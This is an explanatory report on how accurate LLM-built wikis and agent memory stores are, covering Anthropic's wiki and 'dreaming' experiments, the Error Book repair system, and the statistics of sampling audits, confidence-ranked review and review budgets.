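Anthropic built a wiki from about 350,000 internal files of Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. The files contained about 420 million tokens, the word fragments that models read. Over 128 sessions, agents running on Claude Opus 5 wrote and linked pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the files. Anthropic then tested how well a model answered 25 questions using the wiki, a search tool for the original files, or both. *LLM Wiki* reports the share of grading criteria that the answers met.

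| | Early in the building | After 128 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki only | 13% | 48% |
| Search only | 53% | 53% |
| Wiki and search | 54% | 61% |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone did slightly worse than search alone. The two together did best, and the wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. But an eight-point advantage on 25 questions is only about two questions, so chance could account for a good part of it. Building the wiki also used tokens. If the agents had read every file just once, it would take 21,000 questions to save as many tokens as they used.

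The wiki grew from 103 pages after two sessions to only 222 at the end, while the links between pages rose from 766 to 12,893. There were nearly 1,600 files for each page on average, so the wiki must leave out most of what the files contained. This is one good reason to keep the search tool.

A wiki seems to help most when an answer is spread over several documents. On 24 such questions about company mergers, from a set called Harvey LAB, the wiki scored 87% and search scored 73%. When a single document contained everything the grading required, the wiki added nothing. Ming and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions about the works of five Chinese writers. Their wiki beat the best rival system by 8.9 points when the evidence came from four or more documents, but lost by 2.3 points when it came from one. They attribute the loss to the wiki's condensed pages, which sometimes leave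 out local details.

### Bloat, dead links and lost facts

*LLM Wiki* also reports three kinds of failure in Anthropic's research. One wiki had 203 kilobytes of pages for 115 kilobytes of source documents, so a person would have had less to read by going through the documents instead. Some of its pages also had no links leading to them.

Agents also linked to pages that didn't exist. A second pass pointed nine of these links to other pages and created three missing pages. A program can confirm that every link now leads to a page, but not that the three new pages are accurate. A model that writes a page to fix a broken link may well write more than its sources support.

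The most serious failure occurred when several agents wrote to one shared page. Only 41 of the 57 facts that should have been on it survived (a 28% loss). One likely cause is that an agent saved its version over another's additions. The problem went away when the wiki's instructions called for a separate page for each contract.

A reviewer could easily have approved the shared page, because all 41 remaining facts may have been correct. To find the 16 missing facts, the reviewer would have had to go back to the contracts or compare the page with its earlier versions. A simple program could have detected the loss by comparing the number of facts that agents submitted with the number on the page. Changing one instruction was enough to protect every later page. As with UniProt's annotation rules, time spent improving the rules can do more than the same time spent on individual entries.

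### Right answers and true pages

Anthropic's scores measure how well a model answers questions with the wiki's help, not what share of the wiki's statements is true. An answer can fail because the wiki contains a false statement or leaves something out, or because the model didn't find the right page. An answer can also succeed even if the wiki contains false statements unrelated to the question.

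Small error rates would hardly show up in such a test. Suppose each grading criterion depends on one statement in the wiki, and 5% of the statements are false. The score would fall by about five points, too little to distinguish from chance with 25 questions. But staff who looked up 10,000 facts a year in the wiki would get 500 wrong ones.

To measure accuracy directly, someone would have to draw a few hundred statements from the pages at random and compare each with the files it cites, much as the judges of NELL's beliefs did in 2010. To find omissions, they would have to start with a sample of files and check whether the wiki contains what matters in them.

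### The Error Book

Ming and colleagues try to replace much of this checking with automatic repair. Their wiki has an Error Book, a file that records each mistake the system finds, its cause, and a rule for avoiding it. If the model links John V's page to a page on his wife that doesn't exist, the system deals with the error in five steps:

1. Discover. After a batch of documents, a program compares the links with the list of pages and finds the dead one.
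2. Attribute. The system identifies the cause, for instance that the model assumed the page existed without consulting the index.
3. Constrain. It turns the cause into a rule, such as never to link to a page that the index doesn't list.
4. Inject. It adds the rule to the model's instructions for later batches.
5. Verify and close. Every ten batches it rechecks the faulty pages, and closes the record if the error has gone.

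The system also repairs existing pages. Ordinary code fixes dead links, formatting and the index after every batch. At longer intervals, the language model works on problems that require reading, such as unsupported facts and pages that contradict each other.

Ming and colleagues built four wikis this way, three from Wikipedia paragraphs in well-known question sets and one from the Chinese writers' works (AuthTrace). They report the kinds of error the system found in each wiki.

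| Share of detected errors | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | AuthTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead links | 63.8% | 62.5% | 55.8% | 29.1% |
| Source references in the wrong format | 20.5% | 18.9% | 22.3% | 28.5% |
| Other faults of structure | 8.0% | 8.4% | 12.9% | 22.4% |
| Unsupported facts | 5.8% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Contradictions between pages | 1.9% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 7.3% |

At least 80% of the detected errors in each wiki were therefore faults that a reader could see without opening a source and that wouldn't usually mislead anyone. False statements may still have been common, because a model looking for unsupported facts may miss many of them, whereas a program that compares links with a list of files finds practically every dead link. In the HotpotQA wiki, 58 of every 1,000 detected errors were unsupported facts. If the model found only a third of them, the true number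 was 174, or about 16% of all errors instead of 6%. The table also doesn't show the number of errors per page.

Ming and colleagues tested whether the Error Book helped by switching it off and having a model answer 500 questions from each of the three Wikipedia sets. They scored the answers with F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. A score of 1 is a perfect match. LightRAG was the strongest rival system on these sets.

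| F1 score | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without any documents | 0.551 | 0.456 | 0.638 |
| LightRAG | 0.819 | 0.659 | 0.847 |
| Wiki without the Error Book | 0.801 | 0.699 | 0.877 |
| Wiki with the Error Book | 0.839 | 0.739 | 0.911 |

The Error Book raised the scores by 3.4 to 4.0 points, enough to put the wiki ahead of LightRAG on HotpotQA. But switching it off removed the rules and both kinds of repair at once, so the test doesn't show which of them helped. Most of the detected errors were dead links and badly formatted references, so much of the gain may have come from making pages easier to find, with little change in how many of their statements were true.

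Another reason not to read these scores as the wiki's accuracy is that the model, GLM-5.1, often answered correctly without any documents, as the first row of the table shows. It could therefore sometimes have answered correctly even where the wiki was wrong.

Three of the researchers graded 240 answers to the AuthTrace questions without knowing which system had produced them, and they agreed with the automatic grader on 89.6% of the answers. This supports the scores for the answers, although the automatic grader was slightly too generous. Ming and colleagues report no similar check of the wiki's pages.

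### Errors that a model can miss in its own pages

Ming and colleagues used GLM-5.1 to compile the wiki and, it seems, to verify it. As with Grokipedia, if the model misreads a sentence when it writes a page, it may misread it again when it checks the page. A second model from another company might catch some of these errors.

The text the model compares the page with is just as important. Ming and colleagues define an unsupported fact as a claim without a basis in the "source digest" that the page cites. A digest is a condensed version of a passage. If the digest names the wrong father for John V, a page that repeats the error will pass a check against the digest alone. The wiki also stores the full original passages, so a stricter check could use those, but it would require more reading.

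A check for contradictions finds an error only when pages disagree about it. If an update copies a mistake to every page it touches, those pages agree and the check misses it. The check also covers only a sample of the pages. The wiki built for 2WikiMultiHopQA has 5,825 pages, which make about 17 million possible pairs, so comparing them all would hardly be practical.

The Error Book has no category for most omissions. It can detect that a page lacks its section of facts, but not that the section lacks an important fact. It also doesn't cover outdated statements, which Ming and colleagues list as future work. It wouldn't catch a mistake in the source itself either.

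A faulty rule could do more harm than a faulty page, because the model receives it with every later batch. If the system misidentified the cause of one error, it might add a rule that makes the model leave out a whole class of true statements. But the Error Book is a readable file, and a person could probably review its rules much faster than thousands of pages. Ming and colleagues don't test whether human approval of the rules improves the wiki, though such a test would take fairly little work.

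### Memories that agents keep for themselves

AI agents also write notes for their own later use. An agent normally starts each session, or period of work, without any knowledge of earlier sessions, so anything it should remember has to be in a file it can read. A Korean summary of Anthropic's research, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), distinguishes four layers of such memory:

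- transcripts, which record word for word what users asked and what the agent did and saw
- notes that the agent chose to write
- wikis or similar collections that connect the notes by subject
- a short text that the agent receives automatically at the start of every session

The transcript serves as the source, so if a note is wrong, the transcript still shows what happened. Errors matter most in the last layer, because the agent reads that text in every session whether or not it is relevant.

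In one test of memory, agents answered a series of questions by querying a database, received the correct solution after each one, and could leave notes for the next session. With memory, the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.655 to 0.838, and that of the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833. But the correct solutions made it unusually easy for these agents to write accurate notes, and most users don't supply a solution after every task. The Korean summary adds that unverified guesses and outdated notes hindered later work in some of Anthropic's experiments.

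A memory that only grows can be worse than none. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which facts changed after agents had stored them. An agent that kept adding notes without removing old ones scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Checking each note before storing it would not have prevented this, so a store of changing facts needs a person or program to revisit old entries.

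Anthropic's comparison of two models playing the video game *Pokémon Red* also suggests that selection matters. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports what the models had written after about 10,000 steps.

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Characters of notes | almost 1 million | about 43,000 |
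| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 recorded nearly everything, often creating a new file for each battle, object or character. Because the game kept changing, the notes soon went out of date, and at one point the model spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 wrote down strategies and rules it had worked out, and left out details such as its money and position, which it could always read off the screen.

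This is weak evidence that shorter notes cause better play. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, points out that Anthropic describes only one game per model. Fable 5 is also a much newer model, and would probably have won more badges even with Sonnet's notes. A fairer test would have the same model play many games, half with all its notes and half with only some of them.

Whatever its cause, the difference changes how long a human review takes. A person could read Fable 5's ten files in under an hour, but Sonnet's would take a couple of working days, and many would be out of date before the reader reached them.

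### Dreaming

In a process Anthropic calls "dreaming", a model reviews old transcripts and notes between sessions. It corrects errors, merges duplicates and reorganises what is left. The process changes only the files and does not retrain the model.

In another game of *Pokémon Red*, for example, Claude had to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from west to east to reach Cerulean City. It used a building near the western entrance as a landmark but wrote in its notes that the building was on the eastern side, so each time it left the building, it believed it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town, and never reached Cerulean City.

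Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same folder of notes. The model compared the notes with the transcript, found the mistake and fixed it. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

No person had to read the notes for the model to correct this error. The model could correct it because the transcript had recorded the building's surroundings independently of the false note. It would have been less likely to succeed if it had compared the note only with other notes, which were all written in the belief that the building was in the east. But one corrected error in one game doesn't show how many false notes dreaming finds, or how often it changes a correct one.

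Many errors at work are also harder to notice than a fall from a ledge. If an agent notes that a customer prefers invoices by post when the customer said email, the transcript contains the evidence, but the agent's later work may not reveal the mistake. Dreaming would have to compare every note with its transcript to find it. And if the customer changed their mind in a telephone call, the note would be outdated but still match the transcript.

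### Approval before or after the change

Anthropic offers memory to companies that build agents on its models, and several features give people a chance to review it. *agents that remember managed agents memory stores dreaming*, a set of workshop notes, describes dreaming as a background job that runs on an existing memory store and up to about 100 transcripts. According to A2X's recap of the workshop, the job saves its result as a new store and leaves the old one unchanged. A team can therefore read the new store before its agents use it. If the team adopts the store without reading it, the model has rewritten its own memory without human approval.

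Comparing the two stores shows every sentence the model deleted, which makes omissions easier to find than usual. The reviewer can then consider whether any of those sentences should have stayed. To judge whether a rewritten sentence is true, the reviewer would still have to find the right passage in one of the transcripts.

The comparison could be long. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* limits each store to 2,000 memories, each a separate file, and advises developers to keep the files small. A thorough reorganisation might change hundreds of them at once. Reviewers may well read the first few and approve the rest, especially if earlier versions were fine.

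Developers can prevent some errors by restricting who can write to a store. An agent can read and change a store unless the developer makes it read-only. A company could keep its policies in a read-only store that staff maintain, and let agents write only in stores for individual users. A mistake about one customer's invoices would then stay in that customer's store. Agents could still misread the policies, but they couldn't change them for everyone else.

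Other features help after someone finds an error. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session a memory came from. This is much better provenance than the copied labels in GenBank NR had. If one session produced a false memory, a reviewer can look for others from the same session. Developers can also restore an earlier version or remove content from the history, and the workshop notes mention a viewer in which people can add, edit and delete the files by hand. But correcting a false memory doesn't change emails the agent has already sent based on it.

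These controls make review possible but don't show how much of it happens. A developer could count the corrections and deletions in the log, but that count, like NELL's feedback records, would leave out the entries that people read and found correct.

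## How many notes to check: sampling, sorting by confidence and cost

A log of corrections can't show how many errors a store contains, but a random sample of its entries can. If an auditor checks n entries chosen at random and a share p of them are wrong, the estimate has a margin of error, at 95% confidence, of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 384. The formula doesn't include the store's size, so 384 entries are enough whether the store holds ten thousand entries or a hundred million. A small store needs fewer because the sample covers a good part of it. For a store of 1,000 entries, 278 are enough.

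Rare errors take more work to measure. A margin of 3 percentage points is too wide for a store in which 1% of entries are wrong. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) sets a stricter goal, an estimate within 20% of the true rate. By the same formula, an auditor would need to check about 860 entries to meet this goal if 10% are wrong, and about 9,500 if 1% are.

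### When an audit finds no errors

If a share p of entries is wrong, the chance of drawing n correct ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 entries can therefore be 95% confident that at most 1% of the store is wrong.

The margin-of-error formula fails here because it gives a margin of zero when p is zero. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, give an example in which auditors stop as soon as the margin is below 5 points. The store is 90% accurate, but one auditor draws 30 correct facts, stops, and reports exactly 100% accuracy. About one auditor in 24 would draw such a sample. Marchesin and Silvello recommend another formula, the Wilson interval, which puts the accuracy between 89% and 100% in this example, so the auditor would have to continue. *On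 Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) also recommends reporting an interval, and warns that most of the usual formulas can give wrong answers for a finite collection.

These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor catches only a share c of errors, the bound becomes 3/(nc). At a catch rate of 35%, roughly what the experiments with planted errors suggest, 300 clean checks support a bound of 2.9% instead of 1%, and supporting 1% would take 857. The same correction applies when the auditor finds errors. If 10% of the sample looks wrong to someone who catches 35% of errors, about 29% of the store is wrong. An auditor who opens every source probably catches more than 35%, but a team has to plant some errors in the sample to measure its auditor's rate.

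### Cheaper audits

Most research on reducing the cost of audits concerns knowledge graphs, databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, much as NELL did. *KGEval* (2016), tested partly on NELL facts, uses the facts that people have checked to infer whether related facts are correct, so people can check fewer of them. According to Marchesin and Silvello, people judged 91% of a sample of 1,860 NELL facts correct, but these were all about sports, so the figure doesn't give the accuracy of the whole store.

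In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) save time by checking several facts about the same subject together. They estimate that identifying a subject takes 45 seconds and verifying each fact about it takes another 25 seconds. At those speeds, checking 384 facts about 384 different subjects takes 7.5 hours, while checking five facts about each of 77 subjects takes 3.6 hours.

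But facts about one subject are often right or wrong together, so the auditor learns less from each additional one. If the correlation between them is ρ, an auditor who checks five facts per subject needs 1 + 4ρ times as many facts for the same margin of error. At ρ = 0.1, that is 538 facts and 5.1 hours, which is still about a third less time than checking single facts. If ρ is above about 0.26, checking in groups takes longer.

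Gao and colleagues report savings of up to 60%, and up to 80% for a graph that keeps growing, where auditors can build on earlier checks. In an LLM wiki, an auditor could group claims by source document, since opening and reading the source takes much of the time.

A complicated sampling design can also waste effort. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) examined 11,184 automatic links between terms in biomedical abstracts and concepts in standard vocabularies. They checked 2,749 links by hand and estimated that 91.5% of all the links were correct, give or take 4.7 percentage points. They say their design reduced annotation time by about 29% compared with a random sample of the same size. But by the formula at the start of this section, about 134 links drawn individually at random would have given the same margin.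 The extra checks weren't entirely wasted, because grouping the links by term allows experts to correct every link for a term at once.

### Accepting the entries a model is sure of

A random audit fixes few errors, because most entries in the sample are correct. To fix more errors in the same time, reviewers have to look where errors are likely. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) describes a system that directs reviewers to likely errors in records of public data on how batteries age. A language model reads each dataset's web page and accompanying paper, and fills in fields such as the battery's chemistry and capacity. It must quote the words that support each value, and a program rejects the value if the quotation isn't in the source. If neither document mentions the chemistry, the model has to leave the field empty, even if the dataset's name suggests an answer.

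Each value also gets a confidence score from 0 to 1. In selective review, the system accepts values above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of entries that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted entries that are wrong. If reviewers correct every error they see, then

remaining error rate = risk × coverage

share of entries to review = 1 − coverage

For example, if the system accepts 80% of entries and 2% of those are wrong, people review the other 20%, and 1.6% of the store stays wrong. A higher confidence threshold lowers the risk but leaves people more entries to review. Zhu and colleagues set a high threshold for important fields such as chemistry, so people almost always review them, and a lower one for minor descriptive fields.

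To choose a threshold, a team must know how risk changes with coverage. Zhu and colleagues say they report the full curve, but their paper gives no measurements of it. Only 12 of their 41 registered datasets had completed the process.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports measurements from a simpler task, in which Qwen-7B, a small model, answered science questions from the ARC-Challenge test. The researchers compared two confidence signals: the average likelihood the model gave the words in its answer, and the model's own verdict when it checked the answer. The last column of the table applies the formula above.

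| Signal | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Left for people | Wrong after perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 80% | 36.9% | 20% | 29.5% |
| Self-check | 80% | 27.1% | 20% | 21.7% |
| Likelihood | 0.9% | 10% | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Self-check | 46.3% | 10% | 53.7% | 4.6% |

A team that tolerates a 10% error rate among accepted answers would have to review almost every answer if it relied on likelihood, but only about half if it used the self-check. The self-check helped less on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where it lowered the error rate among the 80% of answers accepted from 44.4% to 39.5%.

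### When reviewers miss errors in the queue

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula depends on reviewers being right. Without that assumption, the result depends on s, the share of all errors that end up in the review queue:

remaining error rate = e(1 − sc)

This is the earlier formula e(1 − rc) with s in place of r. If reviewers pick entries at random, s equals r. Sorting helps only if it makes s larger than r.

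Suppose 100 of 1,000 entries are wrong. The system accepts 800 entries, including 16 of the wrong ones, and queues the other 200, which contain 84 errors, for review. Perfect reviewers would fix all 84 and leave 16 errors, or 1.6% of the store. Reviewers who catch 35% of the errors they read would fix about 29 and leave 71, or 7.1%. If the same reviewers read all 1,000 entries, they would leave 65 errors, so sorting saves four fifths of the reading and leaves only about six more errors.

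Reviewers may catch a larger share of the errors in the queue, where 42% of entries are wrong, but the Wharton experiments give little reason to expect this.

Under selective review, nobody reads the accepted entries, so errors the model is confident about stay in the store. The team therefore still needs to audit a random sample of those entries.

### Review queues in practice

In *Plant Memory*, Raj (2026) built a review queue for maintenance records from rice-processing plants. One record reads "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng", meaning someone changed a bearing on the dryer elevator. Software with fixed rules works out which part failed and, where possible, why. It stores each fact with the words it came from, a confidence score, and a status of proposed, verified or rejected. A fact about a bearing scores 0.92 if the record names a bearing and the storeroom issued one for the job, and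 0.75 if only one of these is true. Reviewers see the lowest-scoring facts first.

A language model can also classify the same records. If its answer differs from the rules' answer, the software keeps the rules' answer but lowers its confidence score by 0.15, so a person sees it sooner. Raj had first let the model's answer replace the rules' answer, but this removed 99 real failures from the data because the model classed repairs labelled "Preventive" as planned work.

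The software also looks for missing causes. If a machine has failed in the same way at least twice and fewer than half of those failures have a well-supported cause, the software generates a question for a technician. People wouldn't find these omissions by checking existing facts.

Reviewers can also approve all facts above a chosen score at once, so a fact can be labeled "verified" without anyone having read it. Raj tested the software on 400 synthetic work orders but didn't measure how well the queue works with real reviewers.

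In *From archive to resource*, Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026) used models to extract details from old reports of animal studies at the drug companies Bayer and Roche, including whether the animals had fasted before a blood test. The models also returned the supporting text with its page and section, which helped curators see whether a model had looked in the wrong place or misread the right one. The curators then improved the instructions and ran the extraction again.

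An expert at Bayer took about 25 minutes per study to fill in 44 fields by hand, or 34 seconds a field. The model took 1.6 minutes per study, not including the time a person needs to check its values. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues say the quotations made checking faster, but don't say by how much.

Accuracy differed so much between fields that a team could sort values for review by field alone. At Bayer, an average of 96% of the values extracted for each field were at least partly right, but for the method of anaesthesia the figure was only 32.5%. A hundred anaesthesia values would therefore contain about 68 errors, compared with about four in an average field. For the country of the animals' supplier, 93.4% of the extracted values were right, but the model found only 35.5% of the countries it should have found, so a reviewer would do better to check the entries where that field was left empty.

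### How many errors each check turns up

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, measured the benefit of sorting, using two collections of English sentences translated into formal logic. Two reviewers checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, and found about 42% of the translations in each sample wrong. Language models then judged every translation right, wrong or uncertain, and proposed a replacement for each one they judged wrong or uncertain.

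The next table shows how many items were still wrong after the models' changes, averaged over three models and three collections. The last column assumes that checking an item takes 15 minutes and that reviewers catch 35% of errors.

| Model's verdict | Wrong items per 100 checked | Hours of checking per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| ? | 72 | 1.0 |
| no | 49 | 1.5 |
| yes | 7 | 10.7 |

A reviewer who starts with the uncertain items therefore catches errors about ten times as fast as one who starts with those the model approved. Starting with the longest items, a simpler way to look for difficult ones, worked much less well than going by the model's verdicts.

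With the best model, a reviewer who checked the "?" items first, then "no", then "yes" brought accuracy to 90% after checking 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS. Someone checking the original translations in random order would have to check 76% of either collection. But much of this difference comes from the translations the model replaced before the review. Correcting 5% of items can raise accuracy by at most five points, so about 85% of MALLS must have been right when the review began, up from 58% in the original translations.

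The models' automatic replacements also introduced errors into up to 5% of items in a third collection, whose translations were already correct. In a store with few errors to begin with, these new errors could cancel the benefit.

These tests used a simulated reviewer that corrected every error. If a real reviewer caught 35% of errors, checking all of the original FOLIO translations would raise accuracy only from 57.5% to 72%. In 7% to 9% of cases, the two people who checked the collections by hand initially disagreed about whether a translation was correct, so even experts don't always recognise an error.

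### Errors that spread to new entries

The calculations so far leave out carried-over errors. Let X be the share of the store that is wrong. Suppose new entries are wrong at a rate of

a + bX

before review. Here a is the error rate if every existing entry were correct, and b measures how strongly old errors spread. If people review every new entry, a share (1 − c)(a + bX) of new entries is wrong afterwards. As the store grows, X approaches the value at which new entries are wrong as often as old ones:

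X = (1 − c)a / (1 − (1 − c)b)

This example assumes a = 5% and b = 0.5. For instance, b would be 0.5 if each new entry drew on three old ones and the model copied the error from one in six of the wrong entries it used. X approaches 10% without review and 4.8% with review at a catch rate of 35%. The table shows how much the result depends on b.

| Spread (b) | No review | All new entries reviewed, c = 35% |
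|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 7.8% |

If errors don't spread, this review removes 35% of them. At b = 0.5, it reduces the share of wrong entries by 52%, because the model can't copy an error that someone has already fixed.

Reviewing only new entries improves an existing store slowly. If 10% of 1,000 entries are wrong when this review starts, 8.1% of the store will be wrong when it reaches 2,000 entries, and 5.9% when it reaches 10,000. To speed this up, people would have to correct old entries too, preferably those the model uses most.

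The 4.8% also depends on reviewers checking new entries against the original documents. If they compare new entries only with older ones, they miss every carried-over error, and X approaches 6.5%.

### A review budget for 1,000 pages

This example uses a team with a 1,000-page LLM wiki. Of the figures in this list, only the catch rate has some experimental support, and none of that support comes from wikis. The other figures are assumptions that a team should replace with its own.

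- 100 pages (10%) contain an error.
- Checking a page against its sources takes 15 minutes. At Gao's speeds, checking 20 claims would take about 9 minutes if they all concerned one subject, and 23 minutes if each concerned a different one.
- Reviewers catch 35% of the errors on the pages they check.
- The 200 pages that the model is least sure of contain 60 of the 100 errors.
- Spending 30 minutes on a page instead of 15 doubles the catch rate to 70%.

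| Plan | Pages checked | Hours | Errors corrected | Wrong pages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Random audit | 278 | 70 | 10 | 90 |
| Full review | 1,000 | 250 | 35 | 65 |
| Risk-ranked review | 200 | 50 | 21 | 79 |
| Slower risk-ranked review | 200 | 100 | 42 | 58 |

The hours don't include correcting the errors, which would add seven hours at most if each correction took ten minutes.

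Full review takes about seven hours per error corrected, and risk-ranked review takes about two and a half. The slower version of risk-ranked review leaves fewer errors than full review in less than half the time, but this result depends on the least certain assumption, that more time doubles the catch rate. The Wharton experiments showed that people with very little time corrected fewer wrong answers, but did not show that unhurried people improve with more time.

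Risk-ranked review also depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its errors. If the two were unrelated, the 200 pages would contain only 20 errors, and reviewers would correct seven instead of 21.

The random audit also takes about seven hours for each error corrected, but it estimates the error rate in far less time than full review. The auditors would find about ten errors in 278 pages, or 3.5%, and dividing by the catch rate gives the true 10%. The division widens the margin of error from about 2 points to about 5. A team could combine the two methods by spending 50 hours on the ranked pages and 20 hours on a random sample of 80 others. If the auditors find more than a few errors in the sample, the ranking is probably poor.

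### When to rewrite or delete

Checking a page takes time t and removes a share c of the errors. Rewriting it from its sources takes time w and removes all of them, if the writer makes no new ones. Rewriting is therefore cheaper per error removed when

w < t / c

If checking takes 15 minutes (t) and the catch rate is 35% (c), rewriting saves time when it takes less than 43 minutes. Wiki Education judged that checking the student articles Pangram flagged would take longer than writing new ones, so rewriting them saves time at any catch rate.

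Deleting a page takes almost no time, but readers lose whatever was useful in it. Suppose a correct page saves its readers one hour in total, and a wrong page costs them two hours. Both figures are assumptions. For a group of pages of which a share p is wrong, the average value per page in hours is:

- 1 − 3p if the team leaves the pages alone
- 0.75 − 1.95p if it checks them, at 15 minutes a page and a catch rate of 35%
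- 0 if it deletes them

Leaving the pages alone is best if fewer than 24% are wrong, checking them is best between 24% and 38%, and deleting them is best above 38%. In the budget above, the 200 ranked pages are worth checking because 30% of them are wrong, but the other 800 are not, because only 5% are wrong.

These thresholds fall sharply when errors waste more time. If a wrong page wastes 20 hours, as it might in a manual for expensive machinery, checking is worthwhile once 3.4% of pages are wrong. But above 5.5%, deleting the pages is better than checking them, because reviewers who catch only 35% of errors miss too many. If they caught 90% in the same 15 minutes, checking would be better than deleting until 36% of the pages were wrong.
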